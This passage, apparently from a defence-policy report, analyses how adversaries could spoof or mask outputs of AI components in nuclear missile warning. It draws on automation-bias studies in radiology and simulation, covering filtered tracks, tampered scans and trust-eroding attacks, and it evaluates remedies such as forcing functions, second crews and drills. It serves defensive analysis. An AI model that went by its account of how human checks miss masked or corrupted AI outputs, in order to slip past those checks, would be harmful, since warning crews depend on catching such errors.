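With *h* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.001 the factor is about 0.01, so silence cuts the odds of an attack a hundredfold. Now suppose that an opponent who attacks also succeeds in masking the attack with probability *m*. The system then raises an alert with probability *h*(1 − *m*), and the factor becomes

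(1 − *h*(1 − *m*))/(1 − *f*).

If *m* is 0.5, this is about 0.5, so the absence of an alert should only halve the odds. An officer who learned the system's reliability in peacetime still divides them by a hundred. The table uses these invented numbers.

| Odds of attack before counting the silence | Officer's estimate, using 0.01 | Correct estimate if *m* = 0.1 | Correct estimate if *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
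| 1 to 1,000 (crisis) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1 to 100 (severe crisis) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 to 10 (intelligence points to an attack) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 to 1 (radar reports missiles in a crisis) | 1% | 10% | 34% |

In the first two rows an attack remains unlikely whichever figure is right. The last row is more worrying. It describes a crisis with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, in which a radar alert as reliable as those in the earlier example would bring the odds to about even. If the satellite display is empty, an officer who trusts it puts the chance of attack at 1%, but with *m* at 0.5 the correct figure is 34%. The radar report would look to that officer like the one of October 1979, when a radar had picked up a falling rocket body. So masking can both delay the first warning and lead officers to reject a true warning from another sensor, because they have learned to expect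 two kinds of sensor to agree.

Improving the detector doesn't help much against suppressed alerts. If engineers raise *h* from 0.99 to 0.999, the officer's factor falls to 0.001, but the true factor stays at about 0.5 when *m* is 0.5. As with false alerts, a better record in ordinary use widens the gap between what officers believe and what is true.

Warning crews can measure *h* for ordinary launches fairly well, because governments announce many tests and space launches and other sensors detect them. By contrast, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that trials in real clinics cannot count every miss, because radiologists learn of a missed cancer only if it shows up later. Warning crews still cannot learn *m* from ordinary launches, because an opponent would save masking for an attack.

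Officers could avoid overconfidence by assuming that masking is possible, but this suspicion can make a false alarm from another sensor more dangerous, even if nobody has masked anything. According to Forden, an empty satellite display probably helped to reassure Yeltsin about the Norwegian rocket in 1995. If Yeltsin's advisers had believed that an opponent could blank the display half the time, the empty display would have reassured them much less.

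### Seven rejected tracks an hour

A masked launch might be hidden among the many tracks that the Space Force's learned filter removes as false. Sodders reports 6,500 potential events a month in operations, and an 80% cut in false tracks in a test on stored tracks. As an illustration, if nearly all of the 6,500 are false and the filter works as well in operations as it did in the test, it would remove about 5,200 a month, or roughly seven an hour.

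Suppose an analyst rechecks a random 5% of the rejected tracks, about 260 a month. A single masked launch has a 5% chance of being in the sample, however easily the analyst would recognise it. If an attack produces *k* masked tracks, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 23% for five tracks and 92% for fifty. The analyst would also have to check the sample within minutes, because most of the missiles would have landed before a check at the end of an eight-hour shift.

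Seven rejected tracks an hour is a manageable average, since one analyst could spend about eight minutes on each. Even before filtering, the load averages only nine tracks an hour. Hiding tracks from operators therefore has to be justified by busy periods or by future growth in the number of tracks. A person could in principle review every rejected track, but would look at about 5,200 a month and might go for years without finding a missile.

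The filter may not hide all of these tracks. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that the software would present a track that "doesn't seem like a real missile" to the operator for a decision. This seems to conflict with the Space Force's aim of reducing the false events that operators see. Both accounts could be true if the software removes tracks it rates as almost certainly false and shows operators the doubtful ones. A successful deception could then give a real missile such a low score that the software removed its track.

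Stengel also said that engineers have to add new foreign weapons to the system's training scenarios. Until they do, the filter might reject an unfamiliar missile even if no one is trying to deceive it. The filter lost no real events in the proof-of-concept study, but the study may have included few. If its 100,000 tracks had the same proportion of real events as Sodders gives for operations, one to 1,200, about 83 were real. Losing none of 83 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true loss rate of up to about 3.5%. The developers may well have included more than 83 real launches.

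Breast screening provides a larger test of a filter that discards cases before anyone looks. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) compared what software would have ruled out with what radiologists had actually decided. The software ruled out 223 women who had cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of them but had recalled the other 141 for further tests, so the filter would have lost those 141 cancers.

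The 141 lost cancers are only 0.17% of the 85,220 cases in the calculation, so a filter can look very accurate and still discard many of the cases that matter. The software did keep 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If a lighter workload helped radiologists find between 10% and 70% of those, the net loss would fall to between 134 and 95. Nobody was trying to deceive this software, and the comparison does not measure how often an opponent would succeed. It does show that people who looked at every case caught many cancers that the filter would have removed.

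### Overlooking what is still visible

The West Point study could not measure omission errors. Kahn and colleagues explain that participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, and those who received none moved on to the next round. The evidence on omissions therefore comes mostly from medicine and flight simulation.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports the experiment closest to the case where an alert is suppressed but the launch remains visible in the raw data. The software marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers used it on 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software failed on an unusually large number. Nineteen other readers then saw the same cases without the software. The table gives the share of decisions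 in which readers correctly recalled a woman with cancer for further tests.

| What the software had done | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. When the researchers excluded six that experienced readers judged probably undetectable, the detection rate for unmarked cancers rose to 33% with the software and 54% without it. Limiting the software to advice therefore did not contain the effect of masking in these cases. The researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the readers may explain some of the gap. But the gap was much larger for unmarked cancers than for marked ones, as one would expect if the missing marks had misled people.

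The readers knew from an earlier trial that the software usually caught cancers, and they had been told to examine the films before looking at its output. They seem not to have noticed that it had become much worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion of cancers. Five found it more useful than before because it had placed fewer distracting marks. A warning crew might similarly welcome a shift with unusually few alerts.

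Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something suspicious and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Showing warning officers the raw data would not prevent the second mistake, because an officer could see a faint track and take it for glare since the system had raised no alert.

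People can also overlook something obvious while looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. An officer watching one region closely might miss a launch in another. The risk may be smaller for officers, though, because their job is to look for missiles, while the radiologists weren't expecting a gorilla.

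Experiments on automated monitoring show how attention changes over time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and participants were supposed to notice the fault on the gauge and respond. The researchers had warned them that the software was not completely reliable.

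For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between the two rates. People with the varying software soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, but detection stayed low among people with the steady software. When the researchers switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, the steady-software group improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group. Detection was similar at both steady rates, so predictable software seems to have made people less attentive even when it missed 7 of every 16 faults.

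In a related experiment with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found the same pattern after about twenty minutes. However, when people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the software's failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable it was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. An officer whose only duty was to watch unfiltered data might therefore do quite well, at least over a few hours. But an opponent would be most likely to use masking during a crisis, when most officers would have many other tasks.

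Rarity probably makes omission errors more common. American crews routinely see missiles, but a real missile among the tracks a filter has rejected would be extremely rare, and people tend to miss targets that rarely appear. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied searches for rare cancers with software that displayed its result in a message beside the image. They note that in earlier research, where the software marked the image itself, people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they searched without it. They also found that changing the message affected how many cancers people detected, so the wording of a "no threat" display may matter.

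In *MDEF-AI*, a framework for judging medical AI, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance "AI omission trust". They argue that it grows as a system earns trust, and that it is harder to counter than automation bias because there is no recommendation to question. It may also go unrecorded, because when a doctor misses a disease after the software gave no alert, the incident report shows a human mistake and no faulty advice. Karraz and Shahin propose the idea without measuring it, but Alberdi and colleagues' results fit it well.

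Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites work by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted factual errors. So people are not necessarily worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong, though the doctors missed most of both. Language models used as reviewers were particularly weak at detecting omissions, and none of five kinds of remedy made them usable for this task on a single clinical note. This gives some reason to doubt that a language model checking another program's output would reliably find what that program had left out.

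People may also challenge software more readily than they challenge a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so the result may reflect second readers dismissing false alerts more than finding missed cancers. The second readers also knew they had an opinion to review.

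*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the general case for advisory systems. Its argument is that people mostly fail through fatigue and inattention, that software fails for other reasons, and that the two together should therefore miss less than either alone. A short calculation shows when this survives masking. Let *u* be the chance that an unaided crew misses a launch, and *v* the chance that a crew with the system misses it when the system is silent. If the crew acts on every alert, containment requires

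(1 − *h*(1 − *m*)) × *v* ≤ *u*.

If crews look just as hard when the system is silent, *v* equals *u* and the condition holds however often masking succeeds. An advisory system that only adds alerts would then do no harm under masking, as *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* implies. But if warning crews behaved like the mammogram readers, with *u* at 0.46 and *v* at 0.67, and *h* were 0.99, containment would fail once masking succeeded more than about 68% of the time. If a filter hid the track completely, *v* would be 1 and the limit would fall to about 45%. The real values for missile warning are unknown, and crews are probably much better at spotting launches than these readers were at spotting difficult cancers. But the calculation shows that containment depends mainly on how much less carefully people look when the system is silent.

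### When someone has altered the data

The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment could see the cancers if they looked hard enough. Officers facing altered sensor data would be in a worse position, closer to that of the three radiologists in *CT-GAN* (2019). Mirsky and colleagues gave the radiologists 80 lung scans without telling them that some had been altered. The researchers had digitally removed every tumour from 30 of the scans.

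In the study, the removals had an average success rate of 95.8%. Counted by patient, the radiologists found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of the altered scans, or 90%. They were competent at the task, since they found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings of untouched scans from cancer patients. They also spent about ten minutes on each scan, which is longer than the decision window for some missile attacks. A screening program that examined the altered scans also missed the cancer in 26 of 30 patients.

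The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists now mistook inserted tumours for real ones 70% of the time, down from 99.2%, but they still missed removed tumours 90% of the time. The figure for removals is rough because only five of these scans had removed tumours. The difference makes sense, however, because a suspicious reader can examine a false tumour, while a removed one leaves what looks like healthy tissue. A general warning about deception may therefore protect officers better against spoofed outputs than against masking.

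*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) reports a second experiment, in which five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them fake, and judged whether each was real. Individual readers identified between 29% and 71% of all the fakes, and between 24% and 68% of those from which the researchers had removed a cancer. Two of the five also judged more than a third of the genuine cancer-free images to be fake, so their detection rates for the removed cancers, 39% and 50%, were not much better than guessing.

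The readers then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images. Two became better at spotting removed cancers and the other three became worse, with the least experienced falling from 50% to 22%. The diagnostic software correctly identified 44 cancers before the tampering and classified 42 of those images as negative afterwards. Because the readers were judging authenticity, the study does not show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. They were also looking for fakes in a set that was half fake, which is much easier than noticing one altered image in years of ordinary work.

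*Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025) reported a similar result for brain scans. Sixteen radiologists rated real scans without disease only slightly more realistic than healthy-looking AI-generated ones.

Altering a missile-warning feed convincingly might be harder than altering a scan, because the data keep arriving and several sites receive them. But none of these results gives reason to think an officer could detect the alteration just by looking at the screen. Zhou and colleagues point out that a radiologist can sometimes identify a false image by comparing it with the patient's history and earlier scans. A warning officer could similarly compare the altered feed with evidence from outside it, such as a radar return, another command post's copy of the satellite data, or an intelligence report that missile crews have been preparing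 to fire.

### How much of an attack an opponent could hide

A large missile attack would be very difficult to hide. Hundreds of ICBMs leaving their silos would produce intense plumes within minutes, in view of several satellites. Ground radars, which don't rely on heat, would detect the missiles later. If an opponent had an independent 90% chance of masking each of 200 missiles, the chance of masking them all would be 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. A single surviving alert would make crews look at the rest of the data.

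Many governments or groups could in principle spoof a warning, because spoofing needs no missiles. Masking a nuclear attack is useful only to someone about to launch one, who would face retaliation from a fully warned enemy if the deception failed. For these reasons, masking probably adds little to the danger of a massive attack from silos.

However, the calculation assumes that each missile's chance of being masked is independent of the others'. A flaw in a learned component could affect every missile of the same type in the same way, so the chance of masking them all might be close to 90%. Different launch sites, weather and viewing angles would reduce this dependence. Radar would provide a separate check unless the same component interpreted the radar data or merged both sources into one assessment.

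The defence is weaker against attacks that produce fewer or fainter signals. A few missiles from a submarine near the coast would produce only a few plumes for satellites to detect, and would leave little time to correct a mistake using radar. Cruise missiles fly low and their small engines produce far less heat than a large rocket, so missile-warning satellites and distant radars may not detect them well even without deception. Satellites can detect the rockets that launch hypersonic gliders, but if masking prevented that, ground radars might not detect the gliders in time.

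Even a small attack can have large consequences. If a single missile meant to blind the radars went unnoticed, the warning system might be less able to detect any attack that followed. If the launch of a shorter-range missile at forces abroad were hidden, it would be unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, but troops could lose the minutes they needed to take shelter.

### What a missed or late warning costs

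The harm from a missed or late warning depends on when a country needs to respond. A government that relies on firing its silo missiles before impact can lose them if the warning comes a few minutes late. A government with enough forces that would survive a first strike can respond afterwards, when the explosions have confirmed the attack.

In the earlier example of a submarine attack on a country that plans to launch before impact, radar evidence became informative at minute 5, and the last moment to order the silo missiles launched was minute 10. If masking has removed the satellite report, officers have five minutes to decide whether to believe the radar, explain why the satellites show nothing, and bring in the head of government. An argument about the empty satellite display could easily use up all five minutes. The same argument would be less damaging in an ICBM attack, because about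 fifteen minutes remain after the radar detection.

The definition of containment accounts for this difference because *q* is the chance that officers fail to recognise a real attack *in time to act on it*. "In time" means within the first ten or twenty-five minutes for a government that must launch before impact, but it can mean hours later for one that is prepared to wait. In the second case, *q* could be close to zero for retaliation even if the launch were perfectly masked, provided that commanders and communications also survive.

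The United States lies somewhere between these positions. It keeps the option of launching its silo missiles under attack but says it does not rely on it, and its submarines at sea could still retaliate. But if masking hid an attack, the country could lose its silo missiles, any bombers still on the ground and perhaps the president, who would have had no warning to leave Washington. A late report might put more of Russia's planned response at risk, although Russia also has submarines and mobile missiles. A country with only a few vulnerable weapons would be at greater risk than either, because one unnoticed strike might destroy most of its ability to retaliate.

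Guarding against masking is most dangerous for the governments that need early warning most. One way to guard against it is to set the system to catch more launches, which also produces more anomalous reports. A government that can wait has less need to do this, and can simply investigate any extra false alarms. But a government that plans to fire within minutes has a strong reason to accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it easier for an opponent to provoke a launch by spoofing an attack.

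## Whether training, displays and procedure can restore the human check

Making a warning system more or less sensitive reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Better displays, training and procedures might reduce both by helping officers tell true alerts from false ones. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on people doing other tasks, but apparently not on serving warning crews.

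### Judging first and seeing the advice afterwards

One remedy for spoofed outputs is to have officers examine a track and record what they think it is before the system shows its label. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept advice. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, explain that the order could matter because early advice makes one explanation prominent before people have thought of others, so they may study the evidence carefully and still consider only one possibility. They recommend that people also write down at least one alternative and ask what evidence would distinguish the two. An officer might note that a track could be a launch or sunlight on cloud, and that radar would show which.

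The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed the choices of 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them and was right about 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, so the error combined an omission with false advice. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it or had to ask for it.

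| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately did 41 percentage points worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs recovered 19 of those points, with no significant difference between designs, but containment would require recovering all 41. People also handled wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a crew might well ask to have an effective design removed.

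Later results are mixed. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants made their own diagnosis first, but wrong AI feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing designs made automation bias worse. Overload may be one reason, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

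Advice can also do harm by changing how confident people are in an answer, even if they keep the answer itself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are, so a spoofed output could turn a hesitant report into a firm one.

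An opponent who knew of this procedure would try to deceive officers when their own first reading was likely to be uncertain. The delay is acceptable, since 30 seconds is only a twentieth of a ten-minute window. But masking produces no alert, so nothing prompts the officer to record a judgement. To protect against masking, crews would have to record at regular intervals what the sensor data show, before looking at the system's output.

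### Keeping the sensor data on the screen

If an opponent has fooled only the software, an officer who can see the original infrared data on the screen can tell that a spoofed launch has no plume or that a masked launch has one. Displaying the data also makes deception harder, because an opponent who knows that officers check it has to corrupt the data too.

Showing people the data is not enough, since mammogram readers overlooked unmarked cancers. The wording of the system's output also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged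 features of the case, the bias did not carry over to their decisions.

A warning display could similarly describe a bright source that has climbed for 40 seconds and leave the officer to decide whether it is a missile. The comparison is loose, because the clinicians and non-experts could reach a sound decision without help, while an officer may find a faint track hard to read. A description can also be false, so the data on the screen have to come from a feed that the learned component has not processed. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's nuclear crisis workshop noticed that clear graphs and confidence intervals made the AI's output look credible even when its reasoning was obscure, so a polished chart of processed data could make a false description more convincing.

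### Whether confidence scores and explanations help

A confidence score shows officers when the system is uncertain, which should make them less likely to accept a doubtful alert. In the meal experiment, one group saw a score whenever the AI was uncertain, but did not do significantly better than the group that saw only explanations. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because a percentage does not show people what else the answer might be. Against an opponent, the score has a more basic weakness, because it comes from the same learned component that the opponent has fooled, which may assign a high score to a false track.

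The evidence on explanations looks contradictory at first. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more. But Pham and colleagues cite research in which richer explanations, even incorrect ones, increased over-reliance, and *Who Does What?* reports that Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy.

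Explanations may help mainly when they make an answer easy to check, which would account for some of the disagreement. Anyone can check a proposed path by adding up the lengths of its parts. An explanation of a missile alert would be similarly useful if it gave the satellite, time and location, because the officer could then look at that part of the data. If the explanation were only that the track resembled past launches, the officer would have nothing to check.

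An opponent might also corrupt the explanation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people AI answers with either honest explanations or explanations designed to make wrong answers persuasive. Participants reported almost the same trust in both cases and were most vulnerable on hard tasks. The study mainly measured reported trust, which can differ from behaviour. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A warning crew could likewise report scepticism on a questionnaire and still act on a spoofed alert.

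### Rechecking rejected tracks and running drills

Rechecking a sample of the tracks that a filter has rejected can uncover masked launches, but a random 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including a particular masked launch. Sampling is better suited to measuring how often the filter loses ordinary launches over several months, and it cannot reveal a weakness that an opponent is saving for an attack.

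The reviewers would also go long periods without finding anything. Supervisors could test their attention by planting recordings of real launches among the rejected tracks. If the reviewers found all of the first 59, supervisors could be 95% confident that the reviewers would miss fewer than 5% of such launches. At one planted launch a week, this would take more than a year. An opponent could still succeed by making a launch look different from any of the recordings.

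Unannounced drills would apply the same idea to the whole crew. Some would show a false attack, and others would show a recorded launch with the alert removed but the data still visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes a similar proposal, urging the US government to test nuclear AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and to simulate attacks to see how the software and the operators respond.

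Some indirect evidence suggests that drills would help against spoofing. In the simulated Korean crises, people who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to launch on its false advice. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings about AI mistakes reduced the influence of biased advice. A warning alone may do little against masking, since radiologists who knew about tampering still missed most of the removed tumours. Crews would need to practise comparing their screen with another sensor or command post.

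Drills also change how much an alert should count. If supervisors add a realistic false alert to one shift in a hundred, about once a month, the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of attack in the earlier example falls from 990 to

0.99/(0.001 + 0.01) = 90.

This factor is also correct if, without drills, an opponent causes a false alert in one shift in a hundred. Drills could therefore give officers experience of a false alert rate they would not otherwise see in peacetime. But the lower factor applies to real alerts too. If the odds of attack in a crisis were 1 to 1,000 before an alert, an officer would put the chance of attack at about 8% after it, whereas an alert from an uncorrupted system without drills would justify about 50%.

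Commanders could suspend drills in a crisis and tell the crews, who would then take a true alert seriously again. But the crews would also be more likely to believe a spoofed alert, and an opponent who learned of the suspension could wait for it before sending one. Drills have to run at a position that cannot send warnings to the forces, while another crew watches the real data. Otherwise they could repeat the accident of November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live displays.

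### A second crew without the system

A second crew could watch the sensor data directly and report what it sees before hearing what the first crew's advisory system has found. This addresses both errors and keeps unaided skills in use. There seem to be no published experiments on parallel warning crews, but the meal experiment gives an idea of their value. On meals the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient far more often than people using it, though they did worse over all the meals. An unaided crew would therefore probably be a useful check on an aided crew but a poor replacement for it.

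How useful depends on what happens when the crews disagree. The table assumes that their errors are independent and uses invented rates.

| Who decides | Accept a spoofed attack | Miss a masked attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided crew alone | 2% | 10% |
| Aided crew alone | 5% | 30% |
| Report an attack if either crew sees one | 6.9% | 3% |
| Report an attack only if both crews see one | 0.1% | 37% |

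Containment requires a false-alarm rate no higher than the unaided crew's 2% and a missed-attack rate no higher than its 10%. Reporting an attack if either crew sees one would exceed the first limit, and waiting for both crews to agree would exceed the second. Letting the unaided crew decide alone would meet both limits, but the advisory system would then contribute nothing. It might be better to consult a third source, such as radar, before deciding when the crews disagree. That takes time, and the third source has to be independent of whatever misled one of the crews.

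An opponent could respond by deceiving a sensor that both crews use, or by causing many harmless disagreements until commanders began to ignore the second crew. SAC's comparison of two data routes after June 1980 would have the same problem if false mismatches became common.

### When the opponent wants officers to stop believing

An opponent can gain even when officers reject a false output. If a few conspicuous errors persuade them that the system is useless, they may dismiss it when it is right. *Position* (2025), a paper on how people respond to attacks on AI, argues that people trust AI mainly for its accuracy, so an attack both causes a wrong prediction and leads users to disengage from later help. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may turn to a human adviser even if the AI usually does better.

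*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks of this kind on 225 people. Participants identified birds in photographs, saw the prediction of a model that was normally 96% accurate, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the model fail on five of the first sixteen images. For some participants, these were images people tend to feel sure about, and for others they were chosen at random. Everyone then classified ten more images, on which the model was always right.

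Participants who had seen errors on the easier images agreed with the model less often afterwards (*p* = 0.031). The difference in reported trust was marginal (*p* = 0.07), and how often participants switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it did not differ significantly. The effects were small, with the choice of images explaining about 2% of the variation in later agreement. Because every participant experienced attacks, the study cannot show how much the attacks reduced trust in total. The results suggest that obvious mistakes reduce reliance more than obscure ones, which would help an opponent who wants people to stop relying on the model and does not need to deceive them.

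Whether such an attack breaks containment depends on what officers can do without the system. If they go back to the sensor data and can still read them, they decide about as well as a crew that never had the system, and the government loses only the system's benefits. If the filter has removed the tracks from view, or the command has cut the staff who used to read them, officers who distrust the system have no other basis for a decision. They are then more likely to miss a nuclear attack than a crew that never had the system.

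The West Point cadets and the civilians both rejected good advice in about 44 to 45% of the trials that the researchers counted. That figure is probably too high, but rejecting good advice may already be common. The cadets resisted wrong advice more than the civilians did but were no better at accepting correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two errors may need separate remedies. They cite the USS *Vincennes* as a military example of aversion. Its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as a civilian airliner.

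Teaching doubt can increase this second error because officers will also doubt true alerts, which look the same on the screen as convincing spoofed ones. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, officers trained to assume that an opponent causes a false alert in one shift in ten would put the chance of attack at 9% after an alert. If nobody had tampered with the system, the correct figure would be 91%. To reduce one error without increasing the other, officers need information that differs between spoofed and true alerts, such as a radar return.

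In experiments reported in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), slowing people down reduced over-reliance on advice but not under-reliance. Both fell, and accuracy improved, when people were given reasons to doubt the advice if their trust was high and reasons to accept it if their trust was low. In a warning centre, though, software would have to estimate each officer's trust and supply the reasons. An opponent who had also corrupted that software could use it to argue for a false alert just as an officer began to doubt the alert.

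### What fits inside the decision window

Some of these remedies work during an alert, while others have to be in place long before one. Most are much less useful if the opponent has changed what the sensor picks up.

| Remedy | Time it needs | If the opponent has deceived the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement first | Under a minute | Fails, because the officer's own judgement rests on the same false data |
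| Sensor data on the screen | Seconds to minutes | Fails, unless the screen also shows another kind of sensor |
| Scores and explanations | Seconds, plus time to check what they point to | Fails, and may make officers more confident in the false data |
| Rechecking rejected tracks | Hours for a periodic sample; minutes if someone reviews each track as it arrives | Fails, because the rejected data show no recognisable launch |
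| Drills | Months of preparation | Help only if crews have practised consulting another kind of sensor |
| Second crew | Minutes, if already on watch | Fails if both crews use the deceived sensor |

In the earlier example of a submarine missile fired near the US coast, the officer received the alert at minute 2 and the president had until minute 10 to order a response. If the error is only in the software, the first crew would take half a minute to record a judgement and two minutes to compare it with the second crew's. The check would end at minute 4.5, leaving the president five and a half minutes. If the opponent has deceived the satellites, both crews see the same false plume and have to wait for radar. The comparison then ends at minute 7 and the president has three minutes, the same as without any of these remedies.

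## Which advisory functions would leave an adversarial error harmless

Officers need remedies like these most when an advisory system can affect what they do during an alert. Software that predicts when a radar needs a new part can be wrong for days without causing anyone to misjudge an attack, but software that reports an attack can cause harm within two minutes. A government deciding which uses to allow must distinguish between such functions, and it can use the definition of containment to do so.

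### Three questions

A corrupted output breaks containment only if it reaches officers in time to matter, nobody catches it, and officers then decide worse than they would have unaided. As a rough formula,

added chance of a wrong decision ≈ chance that the opponent corrupts the output × chance that it affects officers within the decision window × chance that nobody catches it in time × extra chance of a wrong decision if nobody does.

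Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opponent corrupts the output in half of attempts and the corrupted output always reaches the officers. They catch nine errors in ten, and an error they miss makes a wrong decision 40 percentage points more likely. The added chance of a wrong decision is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2%. If the opponent could mislead the same crew in 2% of attempts without the system, the system doubles the danger.

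Nobody can know the opponent's success rate in advance, so it is safest to assume that the opponent will succeed. The other three factors give a practical test:

1. Can the output change what officers see or do within the decision window?
2. Can they check it in time against independent evidence?
3. If it is wrong in the direction the opponent prefers, are they worse off than without it?

One favourable answer is enough, because it brings one factor to zero or close to it. But the answers can differ for spoofing and masking, so each function must be judged separately against both. A check counts only if officers would actually make it, which is harder to ensure under masking because nothing prompts them to look.

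The test is slightly stricter than containment requires. A system that fails it could still satisfy both inequalities if its correct outputs helped officers enough to offset the corrupted ones. A government could rely on that only if it had good estimates of how often the opponent's attacks succeed.

| Function | Can it affect officers within the window? | Can they check it in time? | Harmless under spoofing? | Harmless under masking? |
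|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Only through which sensors are working | Yes, over days | Yes | Yes, if routine inspections continue |
| Training and wargames | Only through habits | Yes, over weeks | Yes, if kept off live displays | Yes, if instructors review the scenarios |
| After-the-fact analysis | Only if it changes live software or settings | Yes, over weeks | Yes, if people review those changes | Yes, on the same condition |
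| Sensor fault detection | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if officers don't treat silence as confirmation | No, because it can discredit a true warning |
| Extra alerts, unchanged human watch | Yes | Often, if the sensor data are on screen | Only if an alert does no more than prompt a check | Yes, if officers keep watching as before |
| Track filtering | Yes | Not for hidden tracks | Mostly | No, unless people review rejected tracks as they arrive |
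| Threat classification | Yes | Often, for a single track | Only if officers can read the data themselves | Only if they also check reassuring labels |
| Fused attack assessment | Yes | Only with separate sensor feeds | No, unless officers compare those feeds | No, unless officers compare those feeds |
| Prediction of an opponent's intent | Yes, through what officers expect | Rarely | No | No |
| Recommended responses | Yes | Rarely | No | No, unless the government can afford to wait |

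These verdicts are judgements about typical designs. A display or a procedure can move a function from one verdict to another.

### Functions that work outside the decision window

Maintenance software estimates when a part will fail so that technicians can replace it first. If an opponent made it report a healthy radar as worn out, technicians could inspect the radar before taking it out of service. A false report that a worn part is healthy is more dangerous, because the radar might fail during an attack. But without the software, technicians would have relied on scheduled inspections, so the error leaves the crew no worse off unless the command has cancelled those inspections, perhaps to save money.

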